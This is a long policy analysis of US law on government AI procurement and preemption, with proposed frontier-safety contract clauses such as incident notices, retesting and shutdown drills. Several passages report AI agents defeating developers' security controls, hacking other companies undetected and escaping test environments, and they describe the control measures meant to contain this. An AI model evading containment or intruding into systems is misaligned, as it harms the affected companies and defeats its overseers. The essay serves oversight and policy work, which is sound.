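Wisconsin barred companies from selling to the state for three years if they had broken federal labor law three times within five years. The state argued that it was only deciding how to spend its own money. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court unanimously struck the rule down. The Court called it "tantamount to regulation" because it had nothing to do with the price or quality of what Wisconsin bought and added a state penalty to those Congress had chosen. Since *Gould*, courts have asked whether a purchasing rule serves the purchase or punishes a company for unrelated conduct.

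*Building and Construction Trades Council v. Associated Builders and Contractors* (1993), usually called *Boston Harbor*, allowed a state agency acting as a customer to impose a labor condition on its contractors. The Massachusetts agency was cleaning up the harbor under a court order. Its project manager negotiated an agreement in which unions promised not to strike for ten years, and every contractor on the project had to accept it. An association of non-union contractors argued that federal labor law preempted this requirement. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the agency wanted the work done on time, private builders used similar agreements, and the requirement was "specifically tailored to one particular job".

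In *Cardinal Towing v. City of Bedford* (1999), a federal appeals court turned this reasoning into two questions that other courts have adopted. The first is whether the rule reflects the government's own interest in buying efficiently, judged by what private buyers do. The second is whether the rule is so narrow that its main aim is unlikely to be a general policy. In the appeals court that covers California, a yes to either question is enough.

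A purchasing rule can be unlawful because it obstructs a federal policy. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court reviewed a Massachusetts law that penalized bidders for state contracts if they did business in Burma. Three months after the state passed the law, Congress imposed its own sanctions on Burma and let the president adjust them. The Court held unanimously that the federal statute preempted the state law, even though the statute had no preemption clause. Massachusetts had penalized business that Congress had chosen to allow, and the president could not offer to lift the state's penalties in return for reforms.

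The fourth case, *Chamber of Commerce v. Brown* (2008), concerned a California law that barred employers from using state grants and program funds to promote or discourage union organizing. The Court held, seven to two, that federal labor law preempted the restriction, rejecting California's argument that it was only controlling its own funds. The California law applied across many unrelated programs, and its purpose was to advance a labor policy, not to buy goods and services efficiently. Courts therefore consider a rule's purpose and breadth as well as its form. California's order N-5-26 praises procurement as a way to shape market behavior, which a challenger could cite as evidence of a regulatory purpose.

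Three of these cases involve labor law, where Congress left states unusually little room to regulate. No comparable federal statute covers AI, so the cases mainly help predict how a court would classify an AI condition if Congress passed such a statute.

### Three AI conditions

Suppose the city buying the benefits chatbot requires that no more than 5% of the chatbot's answers mislead residents. Any business buying software could ask for the same thing. The limit applies to one product, and a vendor that exceeds it loses only that sale. A court would probably treat this condition like the *Boston Harbor* agreement.

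Suppose the city also requires the vendor to publish a safety policy for the model it sells. As a customer, the city has reason to read the policy, but a private customer would usually accept a confidential copy. The duty to publish therefore looks partly like an attempt to inform the public. The policy may also cover dangers, such as help with weapons, that have little to do with rent assistance. The city would be in a stronger position if it recorded how the policy relates to the service and required publication only for the model it is buying.

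A vendor might also object that the city is violating the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS must adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule controlled what the groups said outside the funded program. A city can more easily defend requiring a company to disclose facts about its product than requiring it to endorse an opinion.

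The riskiest condition would require a developer to follow safety rules for all its models, including those it does not sell. It would make a sale depend on conduct outside the contract, as Wisconsin's rule did, and would pursue a general policy, as California's restriction on union campaigning did. If the developer is not the vendor, the city would also be trying to control a company it has no contract with.

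*Gould* weakens any comparison between these conditions and the codes of conduct that large businesses impose on a supplier's whole operation. The Court accepted that private companies could boycott labor law violators but held that a state could not. Supporters could better argue that a developer with poor security for its unreleased models may also fail to protect the model the city uses. But this best supports a narrower rule about the systems that store and run the city's model.

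The all-models rule could face a challenge even without a federal AI statute. Courts read the Constitution's Commerce Clause as limiting state interference with trade between states, although a government acting as a customer is usually exempt. In *South-Central Timber Development v. Wunnicke* (1984), Alaska sold timber on the condition that buyers process it in the state. Four justices said Alaska could not use its position as a seller to control what buyers did after the sale. A developer could argue that a city has even less right to control models it isn't buying.

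This challenge might still fail, because a large effect beyond a state's borders is not enough by itself to make a rule unconstitutional. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in tight confinement, although most of the affected farms were in other states.

### Federal policy on state AI laws

The federal government has spent the past year trying to override state AI laws, but its main proposals make an exception for state purchasing. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which directed his advisers to draft legislation preempting state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy of minimal regulation. The draft could not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on "State government procurement and use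 of AI".

That exception covers only the draft legislation. The order also directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money, and agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants. None of these sections excludes purchasing laws. A state statute on buying AI could therefore lead to a lawsuit or cost the state federal money, though a clause in one city's chatbot contract would hardly count as a state AI law.

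On 9 January 2026, the Justice Department created a task force to challenge state AI regulations (Broadband Breakfast, *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations*, 2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a court that the law is invalid. Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has made this point about each of the administration's moves (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

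The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, sent to Congress in March 2026, recommends that Congress preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" but spare requirements for a state's own use of AI, including through procurement. It also says states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". The chatbot test clearly falls within the procurement exception. The all-models rule falls under both the exception and the proposed ban on regulating development, because it is a condition of purchase that governs how a company develops AI.

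Congress had not passed a preemption statute by the end of November. A House draft in June would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, but not those on its use or deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July the draft's sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced a more detailed bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The House referred it to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

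The bill would stop states and their political subdivisions, which include cities, from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and reports of safety incidents. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The bill exempts rules on the procurement or use of AI "by State governments" but does not mention purchases by cities.

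The table applies the July text to the three conditions.

| Condition | If a state sets it for its own purchases | If a city sets it for its own purchases |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot must pass an accuracy test | Allowed, because accuracy is outside the three areas | Allowed for the same reason |
| The vendor must publish a safety policy for the model it sells | Allowed under the purchasing exception | Doubtful if the vendor built the model and the policy covers catastrophic risks; safer if the vendor only deploys another company's model |
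| The developer must follow safety rules for all its models | Uncertain, because the developer could say that rules for models the state never buys do not govern procurement | Probably barred if the rules demand disclosure, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risks |

The gap for cities may be an oversight. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains the sponsors were aiming at frontier safety statutes in California, New York and Illinois. But a court would start with the text. A city could argue a term it negotiates as a customer is not a "requirement" that it imposes. The city's choice of penalty would affect this argument. In *American Trucking Associations v. City of Los Angeles* (2013), the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted two terms in a port's agreements with trucking companies because the port backed the agreements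 with criminal penalties. A city that relies only on refunds and cancellation acts more like an ordinary customer.

An all-models rule that required safeguards but no disclosure, audits or incident reports would fall outside the three areas. A developer could still argue, based on *Crosby*, that a stricter local rule might upset the balance Congress had chosen, because the bill would have the Commerce Department license outside reviewers and would let the department suspend models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk. The purchasing exception might not defeat this argument, because the exception limits only the bill's section on state laws.

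The wording could change. Broadband Breakfast reports that on 19 November Trahan's office called for "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws more protective than the bill. Democrats will control the House from January, which improves the proposal's chances there. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

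Lawsuits have settled little so far. The Justice Department joined a challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Colorado then agreed not to enforce the law against xAI while the court considered a request to block it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. In May the state replaced the law with a weaker one before any court had ruled, which shows that the federal government can influence state policy without winning a case.

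The department also supported xAI's attempt to block a Minnesota ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 September a judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, and the company has appealed. xAI's claim is based on free speech, not preemption. Neither the Colorado law nor the Minnesota ban is a purchasing rule.

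In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement arguing that existing federal law can preempt laws like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the commission lacks the authority to preempt state law.

### Limits in state law

State purchasing law already restricts agencies, whatever Congress does. Most states require open competition for large purchases, partly to prevent officials from favoring particular companies. A condition that few bidders can meet invites a challenge unless the agency can show that the condition serves the purchase.

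In 1996 New York's highest court reviewed two state agencies' requirements that contractors accept union agreements like the one in Boston. It upheld the Thruway Authority's requirement for a bridge project because the agency had studied the likely savings beforehand. It struck down the Dormitory Authority's requirement for a cancer hospital because that agency had no comparable evidence. A city that wants an AI safety condition should likewise write down its reasons before it publishes the solicitation. For the chatbot, it could cite the cost of correcting wrong answers and the harm to residents who miss benefits.

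Many purchasing laws also require agencies to choose the lowest "responsible" bidder, meaning the cheapest one that is fit and able to do the job. In *City of Inglewood–L.A. County Civic Center Authority v. Superior Court* (1972), a public body had passed over the lowest bidder for one it considered better qualified. California's Supreme Court ruled that the law did not allow officials to rank responsible bidders by their qualifications. The court also required an agency to reveal its evidence and let the lowest bidder respond before rejecting that bidder as not responsible.

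A developer's poor security could make it unfit to hold residents' data. The lack of a safety policy for an unrelated research model is a weaker reason to find a developer unfit to run a benefits chatbot. Technology purchases often follow "best value" rules, which let officials weigh quality against price. Under these rules, an agency could award points for safety evidence as long as it announced the criterion in the solicitation.

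Governors and mayors cannot always create such conditions alone. New York City Mayor Ed Koch issued an executive order forbidding city contractors to discriminate in employment based on sexual orientation. In *Under 21 v. City of New York* (1985), the state's highest court held that he had exceeded his powers because the city council had not adopted that policy. An executive can more safely tell agencies how to use powers that a statute already gives them, such as the power to set technical specifications. Excluding companies from all state business on a new ground is more likely to need legislation.

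A city also gets its powers from its state. Some states let cities do only what the legislature has authorized, while others grant "home rule", a broader power to manage local affairs. Courts can disagree about whether that power covers conditions on contractors. In 1923 Michigan's Supreme Court held that Detroit could not set the wages its contractors paid, because wages were a matter for the state. The court overruled that decision in 2016, when it upheld a similar rule in Lansing.

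Even where cities have home rule, the state legislature can often forbid them from imposing a particular condition. Many states, for example, bar cities from requiring union agreements on public construction projects. A state could ban local AI safety conditions in the same way, even if Congress did not restrict city purchasing.

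## Putting frontier safety demands into state contracts

A state that stays within these legal limits still has to decide what to ask for. Most of the terms described so far cover ordinary failures, such as a chatbot giving the wrong income limit. Frontier safety demands cover severe harm from the most capable models, and that harm might be unrelated to the service the state is buying.

### What the demand would have to cover

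California, New York and Illinois have each passed a frontier safety law, with nearly identical definitions of a catastrophic risk. These laws use the same thresholds as the proposed FRONTIER Act for deaths, injuries or damage from a single incident. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the incident must also involve a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or evading the control of its developer or user. Harm from information that was already public does not count.

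Suppose a state transportation department buys an AI agent to maintain its software. The agent can read the department's code, run programs and log in to the servers that control traffic signals. A frontier safety demand would cover whether someone could use the model to plan an attack, and whether the agent might act beyond its instructions. It would also cover how well the developer protects the model from theft and what the developer does after a serious incident.

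Current purchasing terms barely address frontier safety. The vendor certifications and exclusion rules that the Governor of California (2026) requested in March cover illegal content, bias, privacy and civil rights, but not whether a developer told the truth about its safety tests. WMATA's requirement that outputs be "safe" is broad enough to rule out advice on weapons, but it includes no way to test for such advice.

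The closest existing terms are procedural. The federal GSA clause requires notice within seven days of a material weakening of a model's safeguards, and the District of Columbia can order a vendor to stop using a system immediately. A state could adapt both for the transportation department's agent.

### State laws that a contract could borrow from

California's law, SB 53, is the oldest of the three. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, according to GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), and it took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that also have annual revenue above $500 million.

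A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it manages catastrophic risks. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law) also requires the developer to "implement" and "comply with" the framework. Its main subjects include the thresholds at which a risk becomes catastrophic, safeguards, cybersecurity and the use of outside evaluators, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). The developer must review the framework every year, and publish and explain any material change within 30 days.

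Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must include in it the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part (Mayer Brown, 2025). These documents are public, so a purchasing officer can read them before writing a solicitation.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
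|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties a year later |
| Published framework | Yes | Yes | From 1 January 2028 |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 1 January 2028 |
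| Effect on local rules | Bars them | Does not mention them | Bars them |

The incident reports go to government bodies rather than customers. In California, the recipient is the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Before passing SB 53, legislators removed a provision that would have required independent audits starting in 2030.

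Illinois was the first state to require such audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). According to a summary of the law for public-sector readers by the reseller Carahsoft, the auditor can have no financial interest in the developer. The public gets a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. The audit measures compliance with the developer's own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could still pass.

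Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as in New York. If a developer broke the law, an agency that had bought its model could not sue under the statute, which is one reason to repeat the duty in a contract.

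Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws amount to a national standard, because developers will sell the same frontier models everywhere. If so, a state contract that copies the laws' wording would require little that developers don't already do. Developers would have few grounds to refuse such a contract, but it would add little safety.

States can borrow from these laws more easily than cities can. A city in California or Illinois would have to persuade a court that its clause was a purchasing term rather than the kind of local regulation that the state law forbids.

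### Who could check a developer's claims

*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 report by Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the reasoning behind SB 53. Officials face what the report calls an "evidence dilemma": acting too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may expose the public to serious harm. SB 53 lets developers design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence that government bodies can check. The report is about regulation, but a state agency buying AI faces the same problem, because it can read a developer's framework without learning whether the company follows it.

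The report concludes that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also treats the level of detail in the frameworks as an open question. That detail matters to buyers because a contract that requires compliance with a vague framework is also vague.

California passed two laws in September 2026 that could supply the missing checkers. The governor signed both on the same day, according to *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026). SB 813 creates a category of "independent verification organizations", which are AI auditors that the state's Government Operations Agency has recognized as expert in assessing AI risks. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

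A developer may pay one of these organizations at market rates if the payment does not depend on the result. The agency must also set procedures for suspending or removing an organization, for example over a conflict of interest or a cybersecurity lapse.

Developers do not have to hire a recognized auditing organization. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, which sponsored the bill, describes the framework as voluntary, and the law rules out any reading that would make an audit a condition of developing or operating AI in California. It doesn't mention conditions of sale to the state. A purchasing department could therefore ask bidders for a report from a recognized organization, and developers that did not want the state's business could still operate without an audit.

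The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. After that date, nobody may sell a "covered" audit in California without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from assessing their own work. They also can't assign anyone who had a material role in the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months.

Each audit report must state its results, any deficiencies and, most usefully for a buyer, its limitations, including systems or information that the auditor could not access. The auditor must give the report to the company it audited but has no duty to give it to that company's customers, so a state that wants to read the report must require access in its contract.

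A "covered" audit examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of SB 53 compliance seems to qualify, but an audit of a promise found only in a contract might not. For such promises, the contract itself should set out the independence rules and what the audit report must contain.

### The September order and the November report

Nine days after signing these laws, Newsom shortened their deadlines. His order N-9-26 directs the Government Operations Agency to publish its criteria for verification organizations by 1 May 2027 and open the auditor registry by 1 December 2027. The order cites incidents in which AI agents defeated their developers' security controls and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months.

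Newsom also gave the agency until 16 November to advise him on four possible changes to state law:

- placing verification organizations inside large developers' labs
- having such organizations set the standards for checking developers' safety documents
- requiring a verified "kill switch" for frontier models
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include more cases in which developers lose control of a model

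The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November and went further than these questions. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it recommends that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could also order a model to be shut down immediately in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

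None of the recommendations in the governor's summary involves state purchasing. They would bind developers by law, whether or not the companies sold anything to California. None of the four questions in the September order concerned purchasing either. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a commission with formal links to state agencies "deploying or procuring" AI, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), but legislators removed that provision.

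The recommendations need legislation. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January. A bill called the Assure Act has already followed. It would put outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 7 December 2026).

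### Six possible clauses

In the meantime, a state could put frontier safety terms into its own contracts. The table lists six possible terms, written for a contract that the developer itself signs.

| Clause | Evidence the buyer would see | Who could check it | Remedy | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer complies with its published framework | The framework, its dated changes and, from 2028, the Illinois audit summary | An outside auditor | Cancellation and a refund of unused fees | Risks that the framework leaves out |
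| An independent body verifies the developer's safety claims before award | A signed report, including its limitations | A recognized verification organization, once California has some | No award without the report | Changes made after the report |
| The developer tells customers about severe incidents | A written notice within 72 hours and a fuller account later | Cal OES, which could compare the notice with the official report | The state may suspend use without paying | Incidents the developer has not discovered |
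| The developer gives notice of model changes and allows a retest | 30 days' notice, with access to the old and new versions | State staff, with an outside evaluator for dangerous abilities | The state may keep the old version for a set time or leave with a refund | Changes too small to trigger notice |
| The developer supplies evaluation results for the exact version sold | Results that name the version, the test date and the safeguards in place | A state technical adviser or an outside evaluator | The state may reject the version | Dangers that nobody tested for |
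| The state can shut off its own deployment | The log of a timed drill | State staff | No payment until the drill succeeds | Harm done before the shutdown, and other customers' systems |

A state contract could require a developer to comply with its own published safety framework. This is probably the easiest clause to obtain, because SB 53 already requires large developers to do so. It would give the purchasing department a remedy that otherwise belongs to the attorney general. However, the developer writes the framework and can change it, so the state could attach the version in force at signing to the contract. If the developer later weakened the framework, the state could cancel the contract and get a refund.

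AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandated transparency is a better starting point than prescriptive rules, because the technology changes too fast for them to keep up. A contract clause that refers to the developer's own framework avoids listing technical safeguards that may be out of date within a year. But the clause does nothing when a vendor uses a model from a company too small to have to publish a framework. For those products, the state would need to write the few safeguards it cares about most into the contract.

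**Verification before award** would provide the best evidence of the six, but it isn't practical yet. California has not recognized any verification organizations, and its criteria may not appear until May. A state that wanted verification sooner could set its own qualifications for the reviewer, based on the two September laws.

Massachusetts gave bidders 25 days to respond to its request for an AI assistant, which is too little time to commission a serious review of a frontier model. States would do better to accept a recent report the developer already has and require a supplement on anything that has changed since. One report could then support bids in many states.

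**Notice of severe incidents.** Suppose a developer discovers that the model inside the transportation department's agent broke out of a test environment and entered another company's network. In California the developer might have 15 days to tell Cal OES, assuming that the incident met the legal definition, and the department might hear about it from the news. That the September order called for a wider definition suggests that some recent incidents fall outside the current one. A contract can use its own:

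> The Developer shall notify the State in writing within 72 hours of learning that any version of a model the State uses has (a) gained unauthorized access to a computer system, (b) evaded a safeguard meant to contain it, or (c) given a user substantial help toward a weapon capable of mass casualties. The notice shall name the versions involved and recommend whether the State should stop using them.

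The clause covers incidents at other customers and in the developer's own tests, because the state uses the same model. But the 72 hours begin only when the developer learns of the incident, and some of the intrusions cited in the September order went unnoticed for months. A developer may also resist telling thousands of customers about a security hole before fixing it. The first notice could omit technical details if it gave the department enough information to decide whether to switch off the agent.

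SB 53 requires developers to publish a report before or when they release a new or substantially modified model. If a developer publishes the report on the day of release, customers have no time to test the model first. A notice and retesting clause would require notice 30 days before release, the same period that GSA's first draft set for major changes.

The clause also needs its own list of the changes it covers. A developer could loosen a filter on cybersecurity requests, or let an agent run programs without approval, and reasonably say that it had not substantially modified the model. Either change could matter more to the transportation department than a new model would. Staff can retest the agent on a copy of the department's network, but they would need outside help to find out whether the new version can provide more information about building weapons.

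A state should ask for test results on the exact version it is buying, because a transparency report describes the model that the developer released to the public. A government may be buying a separate version, such as Claude Gov, and a cloud provider may run a model with different filters from the developer's own. The developer should state which version it tested and which safeguards were on. If the results include details that would help an attacker, a state adviser could read them at the developer's office.

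Outside evaluators could also test the version before the state accepts it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* does not define "deploy" to include giving someone access to a frontier model mainly for evaluation, so giving a state's evaluator early access should not by itself trigger the duties that come with deployment.

**A tested shut-off** only needs to stop the state's own use of a model, so it is much narrower than the kill switch in the September order, which would stop a frontier model itself. The transportation department would end the agent's sessions, cancel its passwords and scheduled jobs, and block its connection to the developer.

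The department could require a shutdown drill before launch and every six months afterward. An official would order the shutdown without warning, and staff would time how long the agent takes to stop all activity. They would then watch the server logs for a day to see whether the agent logs in again, and check that engineers can still run the traffic signals by hand. The shutdown should work without the developer's help, since the developer might be handling the same emergency for all its customers at once.

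Other state systems would need different backups. California recently launched AskCA, an AI assistant that helps residents find government services. If the state turned it off, residents would need working phone lines and web pages.

The drill is the only one of the six checks that a state can carry out entirely with its own staff, and it has a clear result. The drill and incident notices would be a sensible place to start.

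If the state buys through a reseller, the flow-down limits described earlier apply to most of these clauses. The state can still tell the reseller to offer only models whose developers have published a framework and a transparency report, and it can check this online. The shut-off clause also still works, because it depends mainly on how the state sets up its own accounts and network.

### The case for using contracts

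Contracts can be a fast way to set safety requirements, because an agency can add a clause to its next solicitation. By comparison, the first Illinois audits are more than a year away, and California's new recommendations are not yet law. But this advantage applies mainly to new purchases. California has already announced its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so unless those contracts contain such terms or the companies agree to amend them, the state may have to wait for a renewal. Procurement rules can also be slow to produce results, as with the March order, which has yet to produce a visible certification.

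A contract also lets the department stop using the agent on the day it receives an incident notice, without proving to a court that anyone broke the law. The financial threat is weaker. By the earlier estimate, a developer would make about $2.9 million a year in profit from half of California's state employees. Losing that business for a year would cost roughly as much as the maximum penalty for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois, and a company with Anthropic's revenue could easily absorb either.

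The most persuasive argument for these demands is that states are already customers. They have put frontier models on employees' computers and into services for residents, so they have their own reasons to ask about theft, hijacking and loss of control. A state that buys a coding agent with access to its servers would be careless not to ask about these risks. Tying the demands to the state's own use also helps with the legal tests, which favor conditions that serve the purchase.

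### Objections and replies

Buyers lack the expertise to judge frontier safety. City staff who can't tell whether a chatbot's error rate is acceptable are unlikely to be able to judge a study of whether a model helps people make a pathogen. Sharing experts across agencies would partly address this. *CCST Launches California AI Science Residency Program on Frontier AI Safety* (Friedrich, 2026) describes how the California Council on Science and Technology placed one AI adviser at Cal OES and another at the California Department of Technology in June 2026. The Cal OES adviser, Michael Chen, previously worked at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, and has advised leading developers on their safety frameworks.

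Two advisers with other duties could not review every AI purchase in California. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, and one review of a model could serve every agency that buys it. Other states could also use the findings if California shared them.

Qualified people remain in short supply. Since working on the Carnegie report, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and Chen has moved to Cal OES. Developers, evaluators and governments are hiring from the same small group, so rules on auditors' past employment will exclude some of the best candidates. News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that lawmakers are still learning what AI evaluators do and where mandatory audits can go wrong.

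A second objection is that a state using an acceptance test like the one for the benefits chatbot would have to run about three million trials without a failure to show that a model fails less than once in a million uses.

That is a good reason not to write a numerical failure rate for catastrophic events into a contract, and none of the six clauses includes one. Evaluators can ask other questions, such as whether the model has the dangerous ability at all. For example, they can give people difficult laboratory planning tasks, with and without the model, and compare the results. If the model provides no useful help, they don't need to estimate how often it would.

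If it does help, specialists can spend a fixed number of hours trying to get past its safeguards, which finds weaknesses much faster than asking random questions. This testing can't establish that the model is safe, since a better-funded attacker might succeed where the specialists failed. If they find a weakness, the state should require a repair or restrict the agent's access. It should also keep the shut-off ready in case the tests missed something.

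Sceptics also expect attestations to become a formality, and the many AI FactSheets that lack performance results support this view. A developer could easily attest that it "takes catastrophic risk seriously" and attach a link to its website.

A state can make this less likely by asking for documents the developer must already produce, such as its transparency report and the Illinois audit summary. Developers have more reason to be accurate in these, since the three state laws prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements made in good faith. The state can then ask specific questions, such as which version the evaluators tested and what they were not allowed to see. Even so, the clause will have little effect unless someone reads the answers and is willing to reject a bid because of them.

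The hardest objection to answer is that the harm may come from a model the state never buys. A developer could lose control of a model during training, or use an unreleased model for its own research, and inspecting the finished product would come too late to prevent the harm. Recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments show that a model can cause trouble outside the company without being on sale.

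Contract terms can cover only a little of this. The state could extend the incident clause to unreleased models that share code, safeguards or security systems with the one it uses, because a failure in those models may reveal a weakness in the state's product. A demand covering everything in the developer's lab would face the same legal difficulties as an all-models rule. The state would also have a poor remedy, since cancelling the transportation department's contract would not contain a model running on the developer's own computers.

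Laws are better suited to this problem, and the November recommendations for testing during training and for emergency shutdowns are aimed at it. SB 53 already requires large developers to send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. A purchasing department has no right to read these summaries, but it could require the developer to confirm having filed them, and Cal OES could verify this without revealing their contents.
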